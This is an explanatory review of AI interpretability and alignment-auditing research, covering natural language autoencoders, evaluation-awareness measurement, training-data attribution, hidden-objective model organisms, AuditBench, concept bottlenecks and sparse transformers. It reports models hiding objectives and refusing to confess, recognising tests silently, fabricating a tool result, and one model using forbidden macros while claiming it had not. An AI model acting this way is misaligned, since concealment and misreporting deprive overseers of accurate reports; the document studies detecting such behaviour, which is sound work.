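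Bazzani and Mossing found better evidence for NLAs. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, a book's period or an essay writer's native language. Qwen was usually more accurate when given NLA descriptions of a few of its own activations than when given the document itself. The activations apparently held information that Qwen didn't use when asked directly. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so this test would be less useful for a model that capable.

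Descriptions seem less helpful for explaining why a model made a mistake. Bazzani and Mossing showed Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each correct answer, followed by one with the square beside a wrong answer. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the square to see whether Qwen's answer changed. A judge used the NLA's description to try to tell whether the square had caused the mistake. After the first 100 rounds, neither longer training nor changes to the NLA improved the results. The activations may contain little information about what Qwen would have done without the square.

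### Checking a belief that nobody can observe

A model's suspicion that it is being tested is harder to verify than a secret word, because nobody knows the right answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for unverbalized evaluation awareness, where a model recognises a test but doesn't say so. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, and could use this to blackmail him. In one transcript, Claude declined to do so and wrote nothing about a test, but NLA descriptions of its activations referred to "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

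To measure this more systematically, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from each of Claude's responses and had another model grade the NLA's descriptions. They counted a transcript as aware if at least one description indicated a test. More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 Claude never mentioned being tested. In a control set of 50 transcripts of Claude helping with ordinary coding work, two counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

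The 5% threshold is fairly weak. Because 2 of the 50 control transcripts counted as aware, the true rate for such coding transcripts could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation just above 5% may not differ from the control. The rate also depends on how many descriptions the researchers check. If one description in a thousand wrongly mentioned a test, independently of the others, then checking 50 descriptions per transcript would count about 5% of transcripts as aware (1 − 0.999⁵⁰).

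The sampling can also miss real cases. On the blackmail evaluation, Claude mentioned the test more often than the NLA detected it, partly because 50 tokens cover little of a long response. Checking every token would take a lot of compute, since the NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging neighbouring activations to reduce the compute needed. This helped when a signal lasted for many tokens, as when Qwen made up a result after a tool failed, but it weakened signals that appeared mainly at one token, such as a secret word.

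Researchers can't observe the belief, but they can test whether the measurement changes when the belief should. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered Claude towards or away from evaluation awareness, and the NLA measure rose or fell accordingly on all six evaluations they tried. They also rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to seem more realistic, for instance by turning a chemistry exam question into a message from someone in a laboratory. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several differences were small enough to be noise.

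Šekrst and Geld object that these results would look the same if the NLA were detecting artificial prompts or the format of a benchmark. This is a serious possibility, because probes for test awareness have already turned out to detect format. The NLA sometimes named the benchmark a question came from, and a model can recognise a familiar type of question without believing that anyone is testing it. Comparing prompts that share a format but differ in their evidence of a test would help separate these explanations. Researchers could also check whether the measure predicts when Claude will behave differently.

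Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim only that the measure is useful for comparing evaluations or conditions. A rate of 20% doesn't mean Claude thinks there is a 20% chance of a test. They prefer an NLA to asking Claude afterwards whether it was in a test, because the question might prompt a new inference or a dishonest answer. A verbalizer sees one activation at a time, which limits how much it can infer, and its reward depends on reconstruction. The researchers expect these constraints to make the verbalizer more honest than the target might be, but they haven't shown this.

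An NLA must also express everything in words. If its FVE is 0.7, the descriptions leave 30% of the variation in the activations unrecovered, and the score doesn't show whether the rest is noise or something the target uses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention that a model with a hidden trigger may be unable to name the trigger even when other methods can detect it. A more capable target might also use concepts that don't fit into a few short passages, and readers couldn't tell from a fluent description that one was missing.

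## Training data as evidence about a model

A description of an activation may show what a model represents, but not where the model learned it. Researchers can look for the source in the training data, which people can read without a helper model. Tracing a behaviour to particular examples (training-data attribution) is difficult mainly because a large language model learns from a vast number of documents, most of which change its weights only slightly.

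### Removing one example

To test how a document affected a model, researchers can retrain the model without it and see what changes. Doing this for every document in a large language model's training data would take too much computation. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang applied to neural networks in 2017, estimate these changes without retraining.

The calculation starts from a trained model with weights θ. The loss on an example z, written L(z, θ), measures how badly the model does on that example, and training is supposed to have found the weights with the lowest average loss over all n examples. The estimated effect of removing z is

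θ₋z − θ ≈ (1/n) × H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

where θ₋z stands for the weights that training would have found without z. The gradient ∇L(z, θ) lists how steeply the loss on z rises with each weight. H describes how sharply the average loss curves around θ, and so how firmly the data as a whole hold the weights in place. Without z, the weights can drift in a direction that makes the model worse at z, but the other examples limit how far they go.

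For example, suppose a model has a single weight θ, which is its prediction for every number in the data. The data are 1, 2 and 3, and the loss on a number x is ½(x − θ)². The average loss is lowest at the mean, so θ is 2. For the number 3, the gradient is θ − x = −1. The curvature H is 1, because the gradient rises by 1 when θ rises by 1. The formula predicts that removing the 3 changes θ by (1/3) × 1 × (−1) = −0.33, from 2 to 1.67. The true value is 1.5, the mean of 1 and 2.

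The estimate is too small because H is calculated from all three numbers, but only two remain after the removal. When this model is fitted to n numbers, the predicted change is (θ − x) ÷ n and the true change is (θ − x) ÷ (n − 1). The estimate is therefore a third too small with three numbers, but only 0.1% too small with a thousand.

To explain a behaviour, researchers multiply the change in the weights by the gradient of a quantity that measures it, such as the log-probability of a particular reply. A document gets a high score if removing it would make the reply much less likely.

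For a large network, the scores are rougher than this example suggests. H has an entry for every pair of weights, or 10¹⁸ for a model with a billion weights, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has reached the minimum of the loss, but training usually stops before then. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting the data. It compares three ways of using the estimates in fine-tuning: deleting the influential examples, giving them more weight, and rewriting their replies. Deleting an example may have little effect if others teach the same thing, whereas a rewritten reply can teach the opposite.

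### Shared words and shared themes

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues used an approximation of H to calculate influence in language models with up to 52 billion weights. The most influential documents in the smaller models often shared words or phrases with the text the researchers wanted to explain, while in the larger models the connection was more often an abstract theme. But the scores could still depend heavily on wording, and a document's influence fell almost to zero when the key phrases appeared in reverse order.

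These models are now old, but the change with model size matters for the capability objection. Anyone can confirm that a document and a reply contain the same phrase, but it is much harder to judge whether a story with a similar theme contributed to the reply, especially if the reader doesn't see the similarity.

OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, takes a reply from one of the institute's OLMo models, finds long stretches that also occur word for word in the training data, and displays the documents that contain them. The search takes seconds, even over trillions of tokens. In their survey, Barez and colleagues treat this as verbatim attribution and discuss it separately from methods based on gradients. A match proves that the training data contained the words, but the model may have learned them from a different document, or could have written a common phrase without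 having seen that document. Because the search finds only exact matches, it also misses any document from which the model learned the same thing in other words.

Influence scores can find such documents, but they can also pick out documents for the wrong reason. Suppose researchers ask a model a medical question in French to find out where it learned to give medical advice. The highest-scoring documents might be French cookery pages, which share the question's language but have nothing to do with medicine. *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that earlier evaluations on pretraining data did not check whether the highest-scoring examples had the property researchers were interested in. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. The paper tests for this problem by training models on data in which the researchers know which examples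 have the property.

Another approach reverses the question. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, ask how the model's performance on its training data would change if it had also trained on its own reply. They adjust the weights slightly towards the reply, and slightly away from it, and measure how the loss on each training example changes. If y is the reply and η is the size of the step, a small step towards y changes the loss on z by about

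−η × ∇L(z, θ) · ∇L(y, θ).

This method compares the same two gradients as an influence function but leaves out H⁻¹, the hard part to compute. Berdoz and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on measures of influence, and the method can trace a reply's style as well as its facts to training data.

Different attribution methods can credit different training documents, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. For instance, a company accused of relying on a newspaper's articles could report only the results of the method that gave those articles the lowest scores. Checking several methods would make this harder.

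### A model with a hidden objective

Auditors usually start without a particular reply to explain, and may suspect that something is wrong with a model without knowing what. To test whether auditors could identify a hidden problem, researchers at Anthropic built a model organism with a deliberate flaw that comes from two separate parts of its training.

The flaw concerns reward models, which score a language model's replies during training in place of human judges. The language model learns to write replies that score well, so it can exploit any bias in the reward model, such as a tendency to score long answers higher.

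In the first stage, the developers added invented documents to the pretraining data. The documents discussed a fictional paper, supposedly by researchers at the University of Oxford, that listed 52 biases shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate, and others were dangerous, such as a preference for replies that don't suggest seeing a doctor. In the second stage, the developers trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so.

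The other five biases make it possible to tell whether the model has learned an objective or a set of habits. A model that had learned just the 47 habits would have no reason to act on biases it had only read about, but a model that aims to please reward models would act on those too.

Chocolate in an omelette recipe is a symptom. To win, the auditor has to discover its cause, which is that the model has learned about the biases and exploits them.

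In March 2025, Marks and colleagues reported setting this task for four teams of people who did not know the objective. Three teams found it, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) in *AuditBench*. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that success at this task before their own work depended crucially on access to the training data.

Bricken and colleagues then gave the task to AI agents, which can repeat it many times without remembering the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It succeeded in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it settled on an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Extra attempts probably explain much of the increase, since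 at least one of five independent agents with a 13% chance each would succeed about half the time (1 − 0.87⁵). The researchers developed the agent on this same task, so it might do worse on a new one.

Searching the data by meaning and using interpretability tools were both key to the agents' success. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents could win with one such tool, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), when it had been trained on the same data as the model organism, including the invented documents, and failed when it had not been trained on those documents. The SAE may have worked as a complicated way of searching the data, and an auditor without the data could not have built it.

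### The rerun of May 2026

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit with both an SAE and a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which puts activations into words. Neither tool was trained on the invented documents. The researchers gave the auditing agent different combinations of tools. The agent used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it had no information about the paper by Marks and colleagues.

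| What the agent could use besides conversation | Result |
|---|---|
| NLA | Could find the root cause |
| SAE | No reliable improvement |
| Search of the pretraining data | Did well, and adding an NLA did not help |
| Search of all the training data | Did worse than with the pretraining data alone, but adding an NLA helped |

In a typical success without training data, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then read the NLA's descriptions of the model's activations. Some descriptions identified the behaviour as a known reward-model bias, most often at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. On some prompts, they also mentioned the Oxford study. The SAE had features for individual biases, including one for chocolate in recipes, but apparently none for the idea that connects them.

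The NLA did have an indirect link to the invented documents, because it began as a copy of the model organism, which had already been trained on them. The verbalizer, the half of the NLA that writes the descriptions, might therefore have drawn the Oxford study from its own weights rather than from the target's activations. Results also differed between layers, which suggests that the activations mattered too. The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model, while descriptions from NLAs for a layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned particular biases but not reward models. An auditor would have to know which layer to use, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took theirs from earlier research on the same model.

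For an audit, it may not matter much whether the verbalizer read or recalled the secret, as long as the agent finds it. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the agents' reports, and the researchers extended the grading rules from Bricken and colleagues to give credit for evidence from inside the model. This seems fair, because otherwise an agent without the data could hardly win. But because the grading rules and the auditor both changed, these results are not directly comparable with the 13% and 42% from 2025.

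The agents did worse with more data because of where they searched. They expected misbehaviour to come from the later stages of training, so they mostly searched the data from those stages when they had it. With only the pretraining data, they often searched for "reward model" and found the invented paper almost immediately. However, giving an agent only the pretraining data also strongly hints at where to look, and in a real audit nobody would know which data to leave out. Auditors can still apply this finding by searching the data from each training stage separately before deciding where a behaviour began.

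NLAs helped agents connect a behaviour they had already seen to its cause, but did not significantly increase the number of biased behaviours they found.

A team at Anthropic rebuilt the model organism from Llama 3.3 70B, a publicly available model, and released it with its training data, which made the same design available to researchers outside the company. Simple black-box methods failed to find the hidden objective. An SAE feature related to reinforcement learning was active when the model exploited the biases, although the SAE came from the original Llama model. The team did not run an audit, so it could not tell whether this feature would have led anyone to the hidden objective.

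### Auditing without the training data

Testing on a single model organism can favour the tools that suit the way it was trained, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 of them from Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. For each behaviour, the researchers trained some models on 3,000 conversations that showed it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which a model had behaved that way. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods, which makes four versions of each behaviour.

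An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could not search the training data. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Continuations of raw text, with a helper writing varied openings | 58.0% |
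| Messages that the target writes in the user's place, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Replies that begin with words the helper chooses | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best results depended on the helper. Without it, the same techniques did about as well as ordinary chat, partly because the agent used them badly or not at all. The agent never tried raw text continuation in two-thirds of the runs where it was available.

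The best technique seems to work by getting the model to reproduce something like its training data. When the helper's openings led models to continue raw text, the agent succeeded in 86.6% of runs on models trained on documents with the weaker training against confessing, and in 82.6% with the stronger training. Because these models had learned from raw text, continuing it may lead them to produce text like the invented documents. On models trained on conversations, the gains were modest and largely disappeared with the stronger training.

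Something similar happened with a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. Agents using ordinary chat rarely discovered this, and none of the tools that read or changed activations helped. But when the model wrote messages in the user's place, it invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then asked for feedback while posing as an employee of different companies, and found the favouritism in 14 of 16 runs on a model trained on conversations.

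Tools that use the model's internals helped the agent on some of the easier models. In one case, models expressed doubts about AI regulation when a user raised specific legislation. The agent found this behaviour in one of 16 runs with only chat, 8 with an SAE, 14 with an activation oracle and 15 with the helper's raw text openings. On models with the stronger training against confessing, tools that use internals made the agent slightly worse on average.

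The models hardest to audit were trained on conversations and more strongly trained not to confess. The average success rate on them was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An auditor without training data may therefore do quite well or gain almost nothing, depending on how the developer trained the model, and the auditor probably won't know which applies. Sheshadri and colleagues also caution that deliberately implanted behaviours may be easier to find than those that arise gradually in ordinary training.

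### English prompts, Russian replies

While training Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic introduced a flaw that made early versions sometimes reply in Russian, Spanish or another language to prompts written entirely in English. One prompt that got a Russian reply mentioned vodka, but that word does not seem to have caused the switch. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian before the word appeared, and Claude still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

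Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then counted mentions of languages in the NLA's descriptions of five conversations in which Claude had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, respectively. In each, the descriptions mentioned the language of the reply long before Claude used it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. Claude seemed to have inferred from very weak cues that the user's first language was not English.

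This suggested that someone had translated foreign prompts in the training data into English but left the replies in the original language. From such pairs, the model would have learned that an English prompt can call for a Russian reply. It could predict the reply's language only from traces of the original language in the translated prompt. The researchers searched the training data for such pairs and found some.

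The explanation fits the behaviour closely, including the model's strange attention to faint cues. The best test would be to retrain the model without the faulty pairs and see whether the Russian replies stop. Even without this test, the search gave much stronger evidence than the NLA could have alone. NLA descriptions often contain false details, but anyone with access to the training data can open a pair and see an English prompt with a Russian reply.

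The NLA's output gave the researchers an idea of what to look for. From the replies alone, someone might have searched for Russian text, which would probably have returned many perfectly good examples. Claude also kept writing a wrong answer to a maths problem, such as 48, although its own working gave 24. The researchers similarly suspected that it had memorised maths problems with wrong answers in the training data.

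### Knowledge that no single document contains

Removing documents one at a time can miss an effect that many of them produce together. Suppose a thousand documents state that Anna owns a bakery. Removing one leaves 999, so the model can still state the fact, and every document gets an influence score near zero. The scores may add up to very little, even though removing all the documents would leave the model unable to state the fact.

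A search for "Anna" and "bakery" would at least find these documents. It would fail if the model had inferred the fact from separate documents. One might state that Anna owns the shop at 12 Mill Lane, and another that the shop at that address is a bakery. An influence function could in principle give both a high score, but someone would still have to notice that together they imply Anna owns a bakery.

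Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise a related worry that SAEs may miss concepts that a model forms by "connecting the dots" across many documents. Their audit doesn't test how well a data search finds such concepts, because the invented documents discussed reward-model biases openly. A harder audit would mention each bias in a different document and never use the words "reward model". Agents could then compare an NLA with a data search when there was no explicit statement for either to find.

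A model might give a misleading account of itself, but it can't alter the documents it learned from. This gives training data a clear advantage as models become more capable. However, a more capable model can draw more conclusions from the same documents. Auditors who couldn't draw those conclusions would not know what to search for, and might not recognise the relevant documents if an influence function found them.

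### Behaviour learned by reinforcement

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, so it writes much of the text it trains on. There may be no document that describes the resulting behaviour in advance, so the useful records are the attempts, the rewards and the code that assigned the rewards.

Influence functions also fit this kind of training poorly. They estimate the effect of removing one example while the others stay fixed. But here the examples are the model's own attempts, so changing an early one would also change the later ones.

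Researchers can still study the attempts directly. *Data-centric interp on RL environments* (2026) applies SAEs and summaries written by language models to training runs in the strategy game Diplomacy. The SAEs picked up fine details such as role-playing, garbled output and switches between languages. The summaries were better at revealing strategic behaviour and bugs in the game's code. Adding these findings to the instructions of an untrained agent improved its play, which suggests that at least some of them described useful behaviour. This is encouraging for a game with clear rules and results, but a harmful habit might be harder to confirm this way.

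A record of an attempt can also show what a model did without showing why. In training, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros, which are shortcuts for generating code. It used one anyway and wrote at the top of its script that it had not. The contradiction is visible in the script, but it is less clear whether Claude made a mistake or meant to deceive, and Claude wrote nothing to explain it. The NLA's descriptions referred to misleading the grader.

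Reading a whole training run this way would take far too much compute. At about 500 tokens per activation, an NLA would have to generate about five billion tokens to cover ten million tokens of attempts. Developers could use tools that need less compute, such as probes, to choose which attempts to examine, but they would miss any problem that these tools don't detect.

### Data that outsiders can't see

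OLMoTrace is possible because the Allen Institute publishes its training data. Most developers of leading models do not publish theirs, so an outside auditor would need what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access to search it. Influence functions also need the model's weights, as does an NLA that starts as a copy of the target. The successful audit without training data therefore still required much more than black-box access.

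Outsiders who can only prompt a model and read its outputs can try to make it reproduce its training data, as in the AuditBench experiments. The output can suggest a hypothesis, but it is weaker evidence than a document from the training set because the model may have made it up. The method also works poorly on some models, and a developer can train a model to resist it.

As a compromise, developers could run searches for auditors and return only the matching passages. This would keep most of the data private, but auditors would have to trust that the search covered every stage of training, and they would need a fairly good idea of what to search for. In the Russian case, an outsider could have seen the strange replies and perhaps guessed the cause, but would have needed Anthropic's help to find the faulty pairs.

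## Models built around human-readable concepts

Developers can also design a model to be easier to interpret from the start. A concept bottleneck forces every prediction through a list of named concepts, so a person can see which concepts the model found in an input and correct any mistakes. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues showed in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) how to add a bottleneck to an ordinary neural network by resizing a layer to hold one number per concept.

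### From an X-ray to a grade

One of the two tasks was to grade knee arthritis from X-rays. The first part of the model, g, takes an X-ray x and estimates ten things that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint. The second part, f, takes only those ten estimates and predicts the severity, from 0 to 3.

Training therefore needs X-rays that experts have labelled with both the true severity y and the true concept values c. If the two parts learn together, they reduce

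L = L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ × Σ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

where L_Y is the error in the severity, L_C is the error in one concept, and λ sets how much the concepts matter. With λ at 0, this is an ordinary network. Developers can also train the parts separately, and f can then learn either from g's estimates or from the true concept values.

Suppose that f adds 0.6 times the narrowing and 0.4 times the bone spurs, and that g rates both at 2 for a patient. The predicted severity is then 2.0. A radiologist notices that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and changes its value to 0, which lowers the prediction to 1.2. A probe might also detect a bone spur in an ordinary network, but it wouldn't give the radiologist a single value to change.

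The second task was to identify 200 species of bird from 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the wings are black.

| Model | Error in arthritis grade (root mean square) | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Bottleneck, both parts trained together | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Bottleneck, f trained on g's estimates | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Bottleneck, f trained on true concepts | 0.435 | 24.0% |

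The bottleneck did not increase the error on the X-rays, probably because radiologists use the same concepts when they assign the grade. One version matched the ordinary network with about a quarter of the data. The bottleneck increased the error on the birds by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points.

Koh and colleagues then simulated an expert who supplies the true value of a concept. Correcting two of the ten X-ray concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Corrections also helped substantially with the birds, but a large improvement required correcting several groups of attributes (one group might be all the wing colours). The bird results are optimistic, because the simulated expert never made a mistake and the labels assumed that all birds of a species look alike.

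Correcting a model's concept estimates doesn't always improve its predictions. When Koh and colleagues trained an X-ray model with λ at only 0.01, replacing its concept estimates with the true values made its grades slightly worse, because the model's concepts no longer matched their names.

### Leakage

Suppose two species both have red wings, and a model outputs 0.9 for "red wing" for the first species and 0.8 for the second. Both values round to 1, so the concept prediction is correct for every photograph. But f can distinguish the species by checking whether the value is above 0.85. The number labelled "red wing" therefore also encodes the species, which is an example of leakage.

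A birdwatcher who reads 0.8 would naturally think the model is slightly less sure about the colour. If she confirms that the wing is red and changes the value to 1, f will switch to the wrong species.

Training can strongly encourage this. With the usual logarithmic loss, outputting 0.8 instead of 0.9 for a red wing adds about 0.12 to the concept error. Koh and colleagues weighted the concept error by λ = 0.01 in their jointly trained bird model, which would shrink this penalty to about 0.001. If the changed output lets the model tell two equally likely species apart, it can reduce the species-prediction loss by up to 0.69.

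*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines the amount of leakage as

H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where H measures the remaining uncertainty about the answer y, c stands for the rounded concepts and ĉ for the unrounded ones. If the two species are equally common, the rounded value leaves one bit of uncertainty and the unrounded value leaves none, so one bit leaks.

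Even concepts that are irrelevant to a task can leak information about it. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) describes a model that classifies handwritten digits as odd or even using only the concepts "4" and "5", on data that contains neither digit. Both concepts are false for every image, so they should be useless, but the unrounded concept predictions still help. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) explains that these predictions preserve some of the images' structure.

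Passing only rounded values to f would remove the code in the red-wing example, but also any genuine information about uncertainty. *Promises and Pitfalls* warns that leakage may persist whatever form the concepts take. For instance, a jointly trained model could learn to signal a species by getting an unimportant concept wrong.

High concept accuracy doesn't rule out leakage, so *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes a separate test. Researchers rank the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the answer, then try to predict the answer from the least relevant ones. If the model's estimates of those concepts predict the answer better than the true values do, the estimates must contain extra information.

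Bottleneck models also may not use the right part of the input. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used other interpretability methods to trace learned concepts back to the input and found that they didn't correspond to anything meaningful there. The bird labels may contribute to this problem. Since every bird of a species has the same labels, a network could identify the species first and then predict the wing colour from that.

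### Side channels

A bottleneck can't use information missing from its list of concepts. Developers can add a side channel, a second path that carries unnamed information from the input to the prediction. This can restore accuracy, but it makes corrections less reliable because the side channel may also carry the concept being corrected.

In the arthritis example, the false bone spur added 0.8 to the predicted severity. If 0.6 of that now comes through the side channel, the radiologist can remove only the other 0.2 by telling the model that there is no spur, which lowers the prediction from 2.0 to 1.8.

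Koh and colleagues suggested training the side channel not to duplicate the named concepts. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that do this with adversarial training, in which the model learns to remove information about the concepts from the side channel. If this works, correcting a concept has its full effect again. But the information left in the side channel is still unnamed and could determine the answer.

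Developers can estimate how much a model relies on its side channel by making it predict from the named concepts alone. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), which counts side channels as a form of leakage, notes that predictions made this way can be substantially worse.

### Concept frustration

A missing concept can also distort the relationship between the concepts a model does have. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, illustrate this with a traveller who believes that the Earth is flat and navigates by the distances to the North and South Poles. On the surface, moving towards one pole means moving away from the other. But when the traveller dives into the ocean, both distances can shrink, which the traveller can't explain without the concept of depth.

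To look for such cases, Parisini and colleagues compare a bottleneck's concepts with the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Each concept or feature is a direction in the activations of the same underlying model. The similarity of directions a and b is

S(a, b) = aᵀFb ÷ √(aᵀFa × bᵀFb)

which runs from −1 to 1. The matrix F gives more weight to directions that affect the predictions of an ordinary classifier trained on the same task. The researchers average it over examples that the classifier finds hard to decide. Without F, this would be cosine similarity.

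Two concepts and a feature are frustrated if the similarity between the concepts has a different sign from the product of their similarities to the feature. Suppose the concepts have a similarity of −0.5 to each other, and similarities of 0.8 and 0.6 to the feature. The product of the last two is 0.48, which is positive, so the three are frustrated, with a score of 0.48. For each pair of concepts, the researchers take the highest score from any frustrated feature, then average over all pairs.

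They first tested this on artificial data in which they controlled how a hidden concept related to the known ones. Across 600 datasets, bottleneck models were less accurate and estimated the known concepts less well when the hidden concept conflicted with the known concepts than when it reinforced them or was independent of them. Ordinary classifiers did about equally well with conflicting and reinforcing concepts, so the conflict did not simply make the task harder. The frustration score was higher in the conflicting cases, but the version without F did not reliably detect them.

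The evidence from real data is weaker. One task was to detect sarcasm in 28,000 headlines. Its first two concepts were positive and negative sentiment, which oppose each other but both increase with the third concept, the intensity of the sentiment. The other task was to tell gulls from terns, with wing pattern as the third concept. In both tasks, the score for the first two concepts fell when Parisini and colleagues added the third to the bottleneck. The p-value was 0.0488 each time, just below the usual threshold of 0.05, and came from ten rounds of training on overlapping data.

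The researchers also knew the missing concept in advance. A high score could indicate to developers that their list of concepts is incomplete, and they could sensibly start with the most frustrating SAE feature, but they would still have to work out what that feature means. Frustration also isn't necessarily a contradiction, since a headline can easily be intense and either positive or negative.

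### Concept bottlenecks in language models

A language model can write about almost anything, so ten or even 112 concepts are far too few. Early text bottlenecks avoided this problem by only classifying text. According to *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026), these systems often let a language model propose the concepts, and concept-bottleneck language models from 2025 extended the idea to classifying and controlling text with larger models. *Gated Concept Adapters* instead has a model learn its own concept dimensions at several layers. This removes the need for a list of concepts, but people then have to work out what the dimensions represent. *From Found to Designed* (2026) notes that developers have only recently begun to treat concepts as part of a language model's core design.

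The largest of these models is probably Steerling-8B, which Guide Labs released in February 2026. It has eight billion weights and generates text by filling in masked tokens. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, 2026) got enough labels by building a system that extracted hundreds of millions of tags from documents, merged them into over 33,000 concepts and used these to annotate more than a trillion tokens.

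Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* overstates the role of named concepts when it describes a module that "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts". The company's software documentation lists three parts that add up to the output: the named concepts, an unknown part and a small correction. Classmethod's *Can You See What's Inside?*, a developer's account of running the model, counts 33,732 named concepts and 101,196 unknown ones. The unknown part is a side channel, which Madsen and colleagues' design tries to keep separate from the named concepts.

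Because the model adds these parts, anyone can calculate exactly how much each contributed to a word's score. Suppose the word "court" gets a score of 5.0, of which 2.0 comes from "law", 1.0 from other named concepts, 1.8 from the unknown part and 0.2 from the correction. Removing "law" would lower the score to 3.0. The unknown part and the correction, which have no readable explanation, make up 40% of the score.

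The module is also at the end of the network, after an ordinary transformer has done most of the computation. The calculation shows that "law" raised the score for "court", but not how the model identified the passage as being about law.

In a forum post about *Steerling-8B*, a reader objected that training a model to have readable concepts might only make it look interpretable, without the concepts affecting its decisions. The additive design partly addresses this objection, because changing a concept changes the output. But a concept could still carry information that its name doesn't suggest, as "red wing" did.

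### Transformers with most connections removed

Developers can make a model's structure easier to read without choosing any concepts. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by training models to write Python code while holding most weights at zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

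They tested the models on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each one, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still make the choice with everything else frozen at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the model did depend on it.

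The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections and works in two steps.

1. An early layer computes two values at the opening mark. One detects any quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. When the text has to end, an attention head uses the first value to find the opening mark and copies the second value, which determines the closing mark.

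Another circuit determines whether the model closes a Python list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, and the model writes two brackets if the average exceeds a threshold. A very long nested list should therefore cause an error, because the extra text lowers the average. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02. Gao and colleagues tested such a list, and the model wrongly closed it with one bracket. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. This is unusually good evidence for the explanation, because it predicted a failure that also occurred in other models.

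However, the researchers fully worked through only three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. The six main channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues think the circuit would be hard to trace without knowing the task. Results for single weights are more encouraging. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim could interpret a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models, far more than in dense models.

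Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because current AI chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, so scattered zeros save little time. Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models will never match the efficiency of dense ones and are unlikely to reach the level of the most capable models.

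They therefore tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside a small dense model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's value for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write the other mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. If this approach scales, developers could deploy the efficient dense model and study the sparse one, perhaps only for important behaviour such as deception.

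### Does readability cost more as models improve?

If making a model readable reduces its accuracy more as models become more capable, developers will be under pressure to give up readability in the models where it matters most. The bird and X-ray results show that the loss also depends on how well the chosen concepts fit the task. A bottleneck can lose no accuracy if experts already have the right concepts, but it can lose a lot if their list leaves out something useful.

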